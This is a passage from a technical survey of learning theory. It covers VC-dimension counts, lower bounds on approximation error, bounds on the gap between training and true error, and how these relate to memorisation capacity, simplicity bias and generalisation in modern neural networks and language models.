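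Siegel repairs the argument by also counting the labellings close to those the family produces, as for random labels on a finite domain. Take K = 10v boxes. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, the family produces at most 2^(0.47K) labellings of the centres. For each of these, at most 2^(0.47K) labellings differ from it in 10% of the boxes or fewer, so at most 2^(0.94K) of the 2^K sign patterns are that close to a labelling the family produces. For some pattern of bumps, every network in the family therefore has the wrong sign in more than 10% of the boxes.

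So far the argument covers only the centres, and a network might be wrong there and right everywhere else, so Siegel shifts the grid of centres by a small amount. Changing the first-layer biases shifts a network's function in the same way, so the family produces the same labellings on every shifted grid. No network in the family can therefore match the signs of the same pattern of bumps on any of these grids. Wherever the sign is wrong, the error is at least the height of the bump at that point. Averaging over all shifts shows that the mean error is at least a fixed fraction of the bump height.

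For cones in the plane, this gives a mean absolute error of at least about 0.004/√v, compared with 0.5/√v at the worst point. The constant is about 120 times smaller, but the rate is the same.

Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*, found a more general method that does not require shifting. It answered a question of DeVore, Boris Hanin and Guergana Petrova, who had written in 2021 that VC theory could not be used for average errors. The method starts with as many target functions as possible that are all more than 3ε apart in average distance. If a network family approximates each target to within ε, the triangle inequality implies that the approximating networks are more than ε apart. The family must therefore contain at least as many functions separated by more than ε as there are targets.

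A theorem of Shahar Mendelson limits how many the family can contain, using the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension in which the outputs must be above or below chosen reference values by a fixed margin. For smooth functions, this bound matches the worst-point bound up to logarithmic factors.

Measuring the average error instead of the worst-point error therefore does not improve the rate of approximation for smooth functions. It can make a difference for other functions. Achour and colleagues consider functions with values between 0 and 1 that never decrease when an input entry increases. With two or more inputs, no network of threshold units can approximate all of them with a worst-point error below 1/2. One such function jumps from 0 to 1 across an arc of a circle. A threshold network is constant on finitely many pieces with flat sides, so at least one piece must extend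 across the arc, and its value is wrong by at least 1/2 on one side. The average error can still be small, because the pieces that cross the arc can cover very little area.

### Boundaries between classes

The same distinction applies to classifiers on a continuous domain, where we can measure the error rate as the share of the cube that gets the wrong label. Suppose a point has the label +1 if its last entry is at most f(u), where u is the other d − 1 entries, so the class boundary is the graph of f. If a network uses g in place of f, it mislabels a share of the cube equal to the mean absolute difference between f and g. Approximating the classifier therefore amounts to approximating a function with one fewer input.

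For example, let the domain be a square grid of a million points, and let f have smoothness 1. The number of points below the boundary then changes by at most one between adjacent columns, so there are at most 1,001 × 3^999 possible labellings. Specifying one takes at most about 1,593 bits, compared with a million bits for an arbitrary labelling. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and about 4,000 weights can match every one of these labellings by interpolating the boundary between the columns. A two-layer network needs at least 20,500 weights to match most arbitrary labellings.

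A network with 35 hidden units and 141 weights can approximate every boundary of this kind with an error rate of at most 1% on the whole square. It interpolates f linearly over 34 intervals, and the mean distance between its boundary and the true one is at most a third of an interval. A two-layer network typically needs at least 18,900 weights to fit an arbitrary labelling of a million points with the same error rate.

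With d inputs and a boundary of smoothness s, the corresponding rate is W^(−s/(d−1)). Achour and colleagues report that Philipp Petersen and Felix Voigtlaender proved a lower bound in 2018 that matches this rate up to a logarithm, for weights with a limited number of bits.

*Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (Kinn and Petersen, 2026) achieves this rate for many sets definable in an o-minimal structure, the same condition that guarantees finite VC dimension for most feedforward architectures. Any such set splits into finitely many cells, each bounded above and below by smooth functions of the earlier coordinates. The network approximates each cell separately and adds the results, and its depth does not depend on the error. For a single cell in the plane with s = 2, the theorem allows 66 hidden layers, and reducing the error rate a hundredfold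 takes about ten times as many weights.

For the theorem, Kinn and Petersen require a common limit on the number of cells in addition to definability, and the functions that bound the cells must extend to the whole cube with bounded derivatives. A disc fails the second condition even though its boundary is smooth, because the boundary, as a function of the horizontal coordinate, becomes infinitely steep at the leftmost and rightmost points. We can avoid this problem by cutting the disc into patches and treating the boundary as a function of the vertical coordinate on some of them.

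### Boundaries in high dimensions

With smoothness alone, the rate still depends heavily on the dimension. With 20 inputs and s = 1, halving the error rate takes about 524,000 (2^19) times as many weights. Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, avoid this dependence by applying to the boundary a different condition, which Andrew Barron introduced for functions. When the boundary function is written as a combination of waves, the sum of each wave's amplitude times its frequency must be at most some number B.

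Such a function is an average of simple threshold functions, up to a constant factor. If we pick n of them at random, their average differs from the full average by an amount of order n^(−1/2), as in an opinion poll. The dimension does not affect this exponent.

Caragea and colleagues divide the cube into patches and approximate the boundary in each patch with n hidden ReLU units. A steep ramp then compares the result with the remaining coordinate, and further units set the output to zero outside the patch. The network has three hidden layers. For uniformly distributed inputs, its error rate is at most a constant times d^(3/2)·n^(−1/2), so halving the guaranteed error rate takes four times as many units in any dimension. The constant is again large. With 20 inputs, one patch and B = 1, the theorem requires about 11.5 billion units to guarantee an error rate of 1%.

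A count of stored networks shows that this rate is nearly the best possible. If the number of bits per weight grows only like the logarithm of 1/error, there are too few networks with W weights to approximate every boundary in the class with error below about W^(−1/2−1/(d−1)). With 20 inputs, the best exponent is therefore between 0.5 and about 0.553. This lower bound on the error holds at any depth. For networks of bounded depth, Caragea and colleagues replace the limit on bits with a limit on the size of the weights, because rounding the weights of such a network changes its output very little.

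These rates also depend on where the inputs lie. Caragea and colleagues assume that few inputs fall very close to any one boundary, and show that no useful rate holds for arbitrary distributions. To see why, suppose every input is one of m points at height 1/2, each above a different position u. A boundary with small enough bumps can pass just above or just below each point while keeping B within its limit. Every labelling of the m points then comes from a permitted boundary, so a small network does no better on most of these targets than on random labels.

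## How does the count bound the gap between training error and true error?

So far, we have chosen the weights using the labels of every point in the domain. In practice, training uses only n labelled examples, and the aim is a low error rate on new ones. For a classifier fixed in advance, the training error is an unbiased estimate of the true error. But training selects a classifier that does well on the sample, and some classifiers do well by chance. The more classifiers there are to choose from, the more likely it is that at least one has a training error far below its true error. The count limits how many different classifiers there are.

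### Examples from a finite domain

The n training examples are drawn independently from a domain of m points, where some points may be more likely than others and a point may be drawn more than once. Changing one example changes a fixed classifier's training error by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality its training and true errors differ by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

Two classifiers that agree on all m points have the same training error and the same true error, so there are at most N cases to consider. Adding up their probabilities gives 2N·exp(−2nε²). If we set this equal to a small failure probability p and solve for ε, we find that, with probability at least 1 − p, the gap is at most

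√(ln(2N/p) / (2n))

for every classifier in the family at once. The bound therefore also holds for the classifier that training selects, whatever the training method.

*From Approximation to Emergence* proves the same bound for any finite family. Seldin notes that a finite input space can produce such a family but considers this relatively rare. A more common source is validation, where we use fresh examples to choose among a small set of trained models. With 100 models and 10,000 validation examples, the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points for every model, with probability at least 99%.

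For the ReLU network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units, the layerwise bound on the count over a domain of ten million points is about 72,700 bits, so ln N is at most about 50,400. With a million examples drawn from that domain and p = 1%, the gap is at most 15.9 percentage points. Even lowering p to 10^(−100) adds less than 0.1 percentage points to this bound.

If the weights have 32 bits each, we can add up the probabilities over all 2^50,912 weight settings instead. The gap is then at most 13.3 percentage points on any domain, even an infinite one.

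The bound is much tighter for a network that makes no training errors. A classifier with a true error above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). Adding this up over N classifiers shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, every classifier without training errors has a true error of at most ln(N/p)/n. In the example this is about 5%. The sample size now appears without a square root because we only need enough examples to make a bad classifier likely to err at least once, which takes fewer than estimating its error rate precisely.

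Seldin gives an example where the count is too large for any such guarantee. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or odd day. There are 2n students, we see n examples, and the family contains all 2^(2n) possible labellings. Some classifier fits the examples perfectly, but it can only guess for the rest, who are at least half of the students. Its true error therefore averages at least 25%, and the formula allows a gap of 83 percentage points or more.

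### A second sample

On an infinite domain, N is usually infinite and the direct argument fails. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) avoided this problem by comparing the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, so that only 2n points matter. They had drafted this argument by July 1966. The modern form of the proof has three steps.

First, suppose some classifier has a gap of more than ε on the real sample. We choose it without looking at the second sample, so its error rate there has a variance of at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, if n is at least 2/ε², that error rate is within ε/2 of the true error with probability at least 1/2. When it is, the classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. The probability of a gap above ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2.

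Next, we fix the 2n examples. The family produces at most Π_H(2n) labellings of them, and classifiers that label them the same way make the same errors on both samples.

Finally, we pair the i-th example of one sample with the i-th example of the other, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. The swaps do not change the probabilities, because all the examples come from the same distribution. For a fixed labelling, each pair contributes −1/n, 0 or 1/n to the difference between the two error rates, and the coin toss determines the sign. By the same calculation as for random labels, the absolute difference is at least ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/8).

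Multiplying the factor of two from the first step, the number of labellings and this last probability gives the Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality. The probability that any classifier in the family has a gap above ε is at most

4·Π_H(2n)·exp(−nε²/8).

If n is less than 2/ε², the expression is larger than 1, so the inequality still holds. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used all (2n)! orderings of the combined sample instead of swaps within pairs. They left out the estimate for a fixed labelling, calling it "a simple but long computation". Seldin's version bounds only how far the true error can exceed the training error, so it has a factor of 2 instead of 4.

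The true error depends on the whole domain, but the error rate on the second sample depends only on n points, so 2n replaces the size of the domain. The domain can be infinite, and the distribution of the examples does not appear in the inequality.

The inequality implies a theorem that Valery Glivenko had proved for single real numbers. If the family consists of threshold classifiers on a line that all switch in the same direction, then Π_H(2n) = 2n + 1, and the share of the sample below a approaches the probability of a value below a, for all points a at once. With a million examples and p = 1%, the largest difference between the two is at most 1.3 percentage points.

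For the ReLU network and a million examples, ln Π_H(2n) is at most about 44,300, and the inequality allows a gap of up to 59.5 percentage points. This bound is useless because it allows a network with no training errors to do worse than coin tossing. If we know only that the VC dimension is at most 42,900 and use the Sauer-Shelah lemma, the bound is above 100 percentage points.

The exponent nε²/8 is one-sixteenth of the exponent 2nε² in the direct bound, so the same count gives a gap four times as large. A factor of two comes from replacing ε with ε/2, and another factor of two comes from comparing two random error rates instead of one random and one fixed. The direct bound increases slowly with the size of the domain. For this network and a million examples, it is the smaller bound on any domain of up to about 4 × 10^82 points.

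A similar argument gives a useful bound for a network with no training errors. If a classifier has a true error above ε and n is at least 8/ε, it makes at least εn/2 errors on the second sample with probability at least 1/2. For a fixed labelling with that many errors, the random swaps put all of them in the second sample with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). The probability that some classifier has no training errors but a true error above ε is therefore at most 2·Π_H(2n)·2^(−εn/2). In the example, this limits the true error to about 12.8% on any domain.

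### Can the growth function be taken at n?

Although the training error involves only n points, we cannot bound the gap by applying the union bound to the labellings of those points alone. Classifiers that agree on the whole sample can have very different true errors. If we choose one classifier to represent each labelling after seeing the sample, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

For example, suppose the family contains all labellings of 10,000 equally likely points, and we draw 100 examples. Some classifier in the family is right on every example and wrong on all other points, so its true error always exceeds its training error by at least 99 percentage points. But the expression 2·Π_H(n)·exp(−2nε²) would give a probability of about 10^(−40) for a gap of 90 percentage points or more.

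This matters for a theorem by Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025), in *Approximation and Learnability Via Networks with Finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, a revised version of their *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*. It was Theorem 4.2 in the version of November 2025 and is Theorem 4 in the revision of October 2026. It concerns n examples from a domain of m points, where n is at most m. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, it bounds the probability of a gap above ε by

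Π_H(n)·exp(−nε²/2).

The proof adds up the failure probabilities of all the classifiers that differ on the domain, so it proves this bound only with Π_H(m) in place of Π_H(n). For the ReLU network with a million examples from ten million points, this correction raises the bound on the gap from 28.9 to 31.7 percentage points. The correction grows with the size of the domain, because Π_H(m) increases while Π_H(n) stays the same.

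The family of all labellings does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's exponent is only a quarter of Hoeffding's and its bound is above 1 for that family. A different proof relates the gap to random labels and gives nearly the same result, with the growth function evaluated at n.

### The gap and random labels

Give the n training inputs new labels by tossing fair coins, and then choose the best classifier in the family. Let A be the average amount by which its error rate is below 50%. The quantity 2A is the Rademacher complexity of the family on these inputs. If the family produces N labellings of the inputs, a result known as Massart's lemma states that

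A ≤ √(ln N / (2n)).

To prove the lemma, let S again be a classifier's agreements with the random labels minus its disagreements. For any t > 0, the average of exp(tS) is at most exp(nt²/2), so the average of exp(t × the largest S) is at most N·exp(nt²/2). Since the exponential function is convex, the average of the largest S is at most (ln N)/t + nt/2. Setting t = √(2 ln N / n) makes this bound √(2n ln N), and dividing by 2n gives the lemma.

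This is the square root that limited how well a network can match an arbitrary labelling, with the n training inputs as the domain. It also limits the gap. Compare the sample with a second one and swap pairs at random, as before, but now work with averages instead of probabilities. The average difference between true and training error, for the classifier where it is largest, is at most the average of the largest difference between the two samples' error rates. Each of the two samples contributes at most A to that average, so the total is at most 2A. Changing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality gives

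gap ≤ 2A + √(ln(2/p) / (2n))

for all classifiers at once, with probability at least 1 − p. Here A is an average over samples as well as coin tosses. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a bound of the same form.

Since N is at most Π_H(n), the bound now uses the growth function at n instead of 2n. For the ReLU network and a million examples, A is at most 14.4 percentage points and the gap is at most 29.0. This bound is half the one from the Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality and almost the same as the 28.9 from the theorem of Kůrková and Sanguineti.

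Conversely, a family that can fit random labels well has a large gap for at least one distribution of examples. Suppose each example's label is decided by a new coin toss. Every classifier then has a true error of 50%, and the classifier with the lowest training error has an average gap of exactly A. The largest average gap over all distributions with the same inputs lies between A and 2A, if we ignore which of the two errors is higher.

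The table compares the bounds for the ReLU network, with a failure probability of 1%.

| Bound | Size at which the count is taken | Gap with a million examples, in percentage points | Examples needed for a gap of 5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 32-bit weights, any domain | none | 13.3 | 7.1 million |
| Direct, domain of 10 million points | m | 15.9 | 10.1 million |
| Direct, domain of 10^12 points | m | 21.7 | 18.8 million |
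| Random labels, any domain | n | 29.0 | 45 million |
| Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality, any domain | 2n | 59.5 | 206 million |

With unlimited precision, the direct bound is better than the one from random labels on domains of up to about 4 × 10^20 points.

### Accuracy against consistency

The limit on the gap is about √(ln N / (2n)). A term of the same form appears in the earlier limit on approximation, where the best error rate on nearly every labelling is at least about 1/2 − √(ln N / (2m)). Reducing the count N therefore lowers the limit on the gap but raises the minimum error on nearly every labelling.

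The next table shows this for networks with 20 inputs and two hidden ReLU layers of equal width. The domain has ten million points, and we draw a million examples from it.

| Units in each hidden layer | Weights and biases | Minimum error on nearly all labellings | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 331 | 47.5% | 7.8 |
| 30 | 1,591 | 45.0% | 15.9 |
| 100 | 12,301 | 37.5% | 39.7 |

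Widening the layers from 10 to 100 units lowers the minimum error by 10 percentage points but raises the bound on the gap by about 32 points. In each row, this bound is about √10 times the difference between the minimum error and 50%, because the domain is ten times as large as the sample.

Kůrková and Sanguineti point out that the bound on the gap and the bound on the approximation error require different assumptions. The bound on the gap holds for every target and every distribution of inputs, but the examples must be independent and come from the same distribution. The bound on the approximation error requires only that the labels be independent, although the error itself depends strongly on the labels' probabilities.

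When labels are predictable, the two aims need not conflict. In the earlier example with 90% predictable labels, the usual labelling belongs to the family and has an error rate of about 10% on nearly every target. Since it does not depend on the sample, its training error is also close to 10%. A network that minimizes training error has a training error no higher than this, so its true error is at most about 10% plus the gap. This limit is about 26% with a million examples from ten million points, and about 12% with 100 million examples from a billion points.

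We can also use the bound to choose the size of the network. *VC dimension* (Franc, 2026) describes a method for this called structural risk minimization. It takes a sequence of families, each containing the one before, and finds the classifier with the lowest training error in each. It then selects the one with the smallest sum of training error and the bound on the gap. By this rule, going from 30 to 100 units per layer in the last table would be worthwhile only if it lowered the training error by more than 23.8 percentage points. Because the bounds are loose, the rule can favour a network that is too small.

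### Learnability and sample size

The gap shrinks to zero as the sample grows if the growth function is polynomial, because ln Π_H(2n) then grows only like ln n. A family with finite VC dimension is therefore agnostically PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that for every ε and p there is a sample size that suffices for all distributions of examples. With that many examples, a learning method finds, with probability at least 1 − p, a classifier whose true error is within ε of the lowest in the family.

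The converse is also true. Franc lists four equivalent statements about a family of binary classifiers:

- its VC dimension is finite;
- training errors approach true errors for the whole family at once, at a rate that does not depend on the distribution;
- the family is PAC learnable;
- choosing a classifier with the lowest training error is a successful way to learn it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* credits the version for targets that belong to the family to Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth.

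An infinite VC dimension rules out learning because, for any sample size n, the family shatters some set of 2n points. Suppose the examples are drawn uniformly from these points and each point is labeled by a coin toss. As in the birthday example, a classifier can match the sample perfectly, but it can only guess the labels of the points outside the sample, which are at least half of the set. Seldin deduces that, with probability at least 12.5%, some classifier has a gap of at least 12.5 percentage points, however large n is.

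The same argument applies to a finite VC dimension when the sample is too small. For example, the deep ReLU network of Bartlett and colleagues that reads labels from the digits of its weights shatters 20,000 points with only 1,642 weights and biases. If we label these points by coin tosses and draw 10,000 examples, about 61% of the points do not appear in the sample. Any learning method then has an average true error of about 30%, even though some setting of the weights matches all 20,000 labels.

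In terms of the VC dimension v, the required number of examples is at most of order

(v + ln(1/p)) / ε².

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality alone gives v·ln(1/ε) in place of v, and a more refined proof removes the logarithm. If the target belongs to the family, so that a classifier without errors exists, a sample of order

(v·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/p)) / ε

is enough. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many examples in general, but only slightly more than twice as many when an error-free classifier exists.

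On a finite domain, every family is learnable in this sense, so the equivalence does not show whether a particular sample is large enough.

A family with infinite VC dimension can also be learnable under some distributions. For a single distribution, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved an exact condition based on the base-2 logarithm of the count on n random points, averaged over samples and divided by n. As n grows, this number of bits per point always approaches a limit between 0 and 1. The largest gap between training error and true error in the family tends to zero, in probability, exactly when the limit is 0. If the limit is positive, the family shatters a fixed fraction of the points in nearly every large sample, so it can fit one sample while making many errors on the next.

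Classifiers whose +1 region is convex illustrate the condition. If the inputs lie on a line, the count is polynomial, so the number of bits per point tends to 0 and the gap disappears. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the family shatters every set of points, so the number of bits per point is 1 and a large gap remains at every sample size.

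## Does the count explain how large modern networks behave?

The count N restricts a network only if log₂ N is small compared with the number of bits in the training labels. Many image classifiers have enough weights to match any labels on their training images, and the bounds then allow any gap between training error and true error. Language models usually train on far more text than their weights could store, so even a crude count can give a useful bound for them. Both kinds of network generalise better than the plain count guarantees, partly because the count treats all functions alike, while training reaches some far more easily than others.

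### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of standard image collections with random ones. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the networks still fitted the training images perfectly with the same training settings. Their error rate on new images was 90%, the same as guessing. Networks of the same kind trained on the real labels also fit the training images closely but make few errors on new ones.

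This rules out explanations based on any bound that depends only on the family, the inputs and the number of examples. Such a bound has the same value for real labels as for random ones. With random labels, the gap between training error and true error is 90 percentage points, so the bound must allow a gap that large in both cases. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality and the bound based on random labels are both of this kind. For two classes, a family that matches every labelling of the n training inputs has an average fit A of 50 percentage points, so the limit 2A on the gap is 100 points.

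*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the experiment is also evidence that training can reach more than a small, simple part of the family. If it could reach only simple classifiers, it would fail to fit random labels, and the training error would be high. Zhang and colleagues also found that regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions during training, can improve accuracy on new images but is not necessary for a small gap. Later researchers have therefore studied which of the many networks that fit the data training tends to find.

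### When tokens far outnumber weights

A language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, so every token serves as a label. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that about 20 training tokens per weight give the best results for a given amount of computation. Many developers use far more, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio for contemporary models at 100 or more, and mentions a 2024 model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, or 1,875 per weight.

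If each weight has 16 bits, a model with W weights can compute at most 2^(16W) functions. Tokens in a text are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. But we can fix the text before each token and ask how often the model would be wrong if that token were drawn again. Azuma's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's to such sequences, then gives the familiar limit of √(ln N / (2n)) for n tokens. The next table assumes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token carries 15.6 bits.

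| Tokens per weight | Bits of labels per weight | Largest gap in next-token error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 312 | 53 |
| 100 | 1,560 | 24 |
| 1,875 | 29,300 | 5.4 |

The bound is too weak to be very useful at 20 tokens per weight. It is informative at 1,875 tokens per weight, although the only information it uses about the model is its file size. A geometric count would not improve the bound. For definable networks that count is at most C·m^W, and with 15 trillion tokens the factor m^W alone contributes about 44 bits per weight.

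### What training actually stores

Sixteen bits per weight is an upper limit, and several groups have measured how many bits per weight networks can store through training. Morris and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains 704 bits and has no pattern, so a network can predict it better than chance only by storing information about it. A network's predictions define a compression code in which tokens predicted with higher probability get shorter codewords. The number of bits stored is the number this code saves on the training data.

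Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset until this number levelled off, at roughly 3.6 bits per weight for networks with about 100,000 to 20 million weights. The average was 3.5 with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little storage. They used larger models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, in a separate experiment on ordinary text, which tested whether an observer can tell which passages a model was trained on.

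These measurements are lower bounds on log₂ N per weight, where N now counts different sets of predicted probabilities instead of labellings. A predictor fixed before the random data are drawn can shorten them by M bits or more only if it gives them at least 2^M times their true probability. Its probabilities add up to 1, so this happens with probability at most 2^(−M). For N predictors, the probability that at least one saves M bits is at most N × 2^(−M), so training can regularly save M bits only if log₂ N is at least about M.

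The true value of log₂ N may be much higher, because training may not find the best weights. A single threshold unit with 100 binary inputs has a capacity of about 94 bits per weight if its weights are exact. Two later studies show how much the measurement depends on the setup.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on four-token inputs with one random label each and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. Their networks had to predict only one token per sequence, while those of Morris and colleagues had to predict all 64. Song and Ye also found that the number of passes through the data needed to fit random labels grew exponentially with the fraction of capacity in use. By their fitted formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes and filling half takes about 3,100.

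In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. LoRA, the method they studied most, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. They used the same kind of random sequences and trained for up to 256,000 steps on a model with 2.2 million weights.

| What Tan and colleagues trained | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
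|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Large LoRA adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA adapter on feedforward layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA adapter on attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |

After 16,000 steps, the readings were 14 to 34% lower than after 256,000, and they were still rising slightly at the end. In another test, Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen model with random weights and measured only 0.71 bits per trainable weight. Adding one more trainable number, which scaled the model's outputs, raised this to 3.23. Without that scaling, the frozen model could not make confident predictions, so the first measurement missed most of the adapter's capacity.

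A network with enough capacity to memorise its training labels need not do so if the task has a pattern. Song and Ye also trained their networks on half of all possible problems in division modulo a prime number. For the prime 139, the training answers contain about 68,500 bits if we treat them as random, which would fill a network of about 87,000 weights. Somewhat larger networks could have memorised the answers, but they learned the general rule as soon as they fitted the training problems. Networks consistently memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking, only when they were large enough to memorise faster than they could find the rule.

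### Cells of very different sizes

The count treats every function equally, but the cells in weight space can have very different sizes. For a threshold unit with one input and data points at 1, 2 and 3, the six cells are wedges around the origin. The wedges measure about 153 degrees for each of the two constant labellings, 18 degrees for each of the two that separate the point 1 from the others, and 8 degrees for each of the two that separate the point 3. If we draw the weight and the bias from the same normal distribution centred on zero, all directions are equally likely, so the unit produces a constant labelling 85% of the time.

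In a deeper network, many cells can give the same function, and the function's probability under random weights is the total share of those cells. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis estimated these probabilities for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The 128 possible inputs can be labelled in 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, ways, and the network can produce almost all of these labellings. If they were equally likely, a hundred million random draws of the weights would almost certainly not give the same one twice. But some labellings came up repeatedly, and these tended to be simple, in the sense that a standard compression method can shorten the list of 128 labels considerably.

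*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives an intuitive reason. A complex function usually requires the weights to satisfy more conditions than a simple one, and each extra condition reduces the volume of weights available.

Such a bias might accompany good generalisation without causing it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) by changing the strength of the bias. In their ten-layer tanh networks, widening the distribution of the initial weights weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random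 among the 2^64 labellings consistent with the training data did no better than chance on any target.

Only a very strong bias has this effect, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks with the stronger bias, the probability of an individual function falls about as fast as the number of functions rises, so random weights produce simple and complex functions about equally often. In the networks with the weakest bias, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumber simple ones by so much that random weights nearly always produce a complex one.

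### How much does volume explain?

Networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the training error, rather than by drawing weights at random. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis: among networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more of weight space than those that generalise badly. Gradient descent would then find good networks mainly because there are so many of them. They drew random weights until a network fitted the training data, and found that the results resembled those of gradient descent. The tasks were very simple, as Scherlis and Belrose note in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025).

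Researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent behaves like uniform sampling from the networks that fit the data. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) describes it as increasingly evident that it does. Peleg and Hein concluded otherwise in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). In their experiments, wider layers improved the networks found by gradient descent but made little difference to randomly sampled ones, so gradient descent must add a bias of its own.

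In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) traced part of the disagreement to the amount of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, because random guessing takes too long with more. Pakman's team instead used a method from statistical physics, a random walk through weight space that is corrected to spend as much time at rare accuracies as at common ones. They used the corrections to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, each restricted to −1 or +1. The table shows its accuracy on new images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten classes.

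| Training images | Digits, random fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The labels of 600 images contain about 2,000 bits, while the weights contain 75,958 bits, so a plain count of weight settings gives no guarantee of accuracy on new images. Yet a typical network that fits 600 digits classifies 75% of new ones correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The architecture and the data alone therefore account for most of the accuracy, and gradient descent adds 13.5 percentage points. Its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, but for a deeper network on the digits it rose from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. The experiment does not show what happens with continuous weights and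 millions of examples.

### A weighted count

We can build unequal importance into the bounds. Before seeing the data, give each function h a weight P(h), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. The direct bound on the gap allowed the same failure probability for each of the N functions. If we instead allow h a failure probability of p × P(h), the total is still at most p, and with probability at least 1 − p the gap for every h is at most

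√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2/p)) / (2n)).

This is known as an Occam bound. With equal weights of 1/N, it reduces to the direct bound. A function without training errors has a true error of at most (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/p))/n. Suppose we draw 64 examples from the 128 inputs of the Boolean experiment and set p to 1%. With equal weights for all 2^128 functions, the bound is 146%, which is useless. For a function that random network weights produce once in a million draws, we can use that probability as P(h), and the bound is 29%.

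Pakman and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of guessing. If random weights fit the training sample with probability P, finding a network that fits takes 1/P guesses on average. That network is comparable to one chosen from a family of 1/P functions, however many functions the architecture can compute.

We can also derive the weights P(h) from description lengths. If we fix in advance a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and L(h) is the length in bits of the codeword for h, then the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as the weights P(h), and ln(1/P(h)) is L(h) × ln 2. The bound for stored weights is the special case in which every codeword has the full length. For the earlier ReLU network with 1,591 weights and biases of 32 bits each, the gap with a million examples was at most 13.3 percentage points. If we can round the trained weights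 to four bits each without losing accuracy, the limit falls to 4.7 points.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from a single function to a random choice among many. The penalty is then the relative entropy between the distribution of networks after training and a distribution fixed beforehand. If the distribution after training is uniform over a region that random weights fall in with probability v, the penalty is ln(1/v), so it is smaller for a network in a large region of equally good weights than for one in a small region.

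### Numbers for language models

The first useful bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent examples. Models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so these bounds required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance. Finzi and colleagues instead work token by token, with the preceding text fixed. They measure loss in nats per token, where a loss of x nats corresponds to choosing among e^x equally likely tokens. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats.

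Let c be the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. The two largest terms in their bound on the gap are

c × ln V + √(2c),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The first term is proportional to c, while Azuma's inequality would give its square root, which is larger when c is small. The improvement comes from using the measured variation of the loss instead of its largest possible value. The second term is the price of mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions, so that no single token can cause an unlimited loss.

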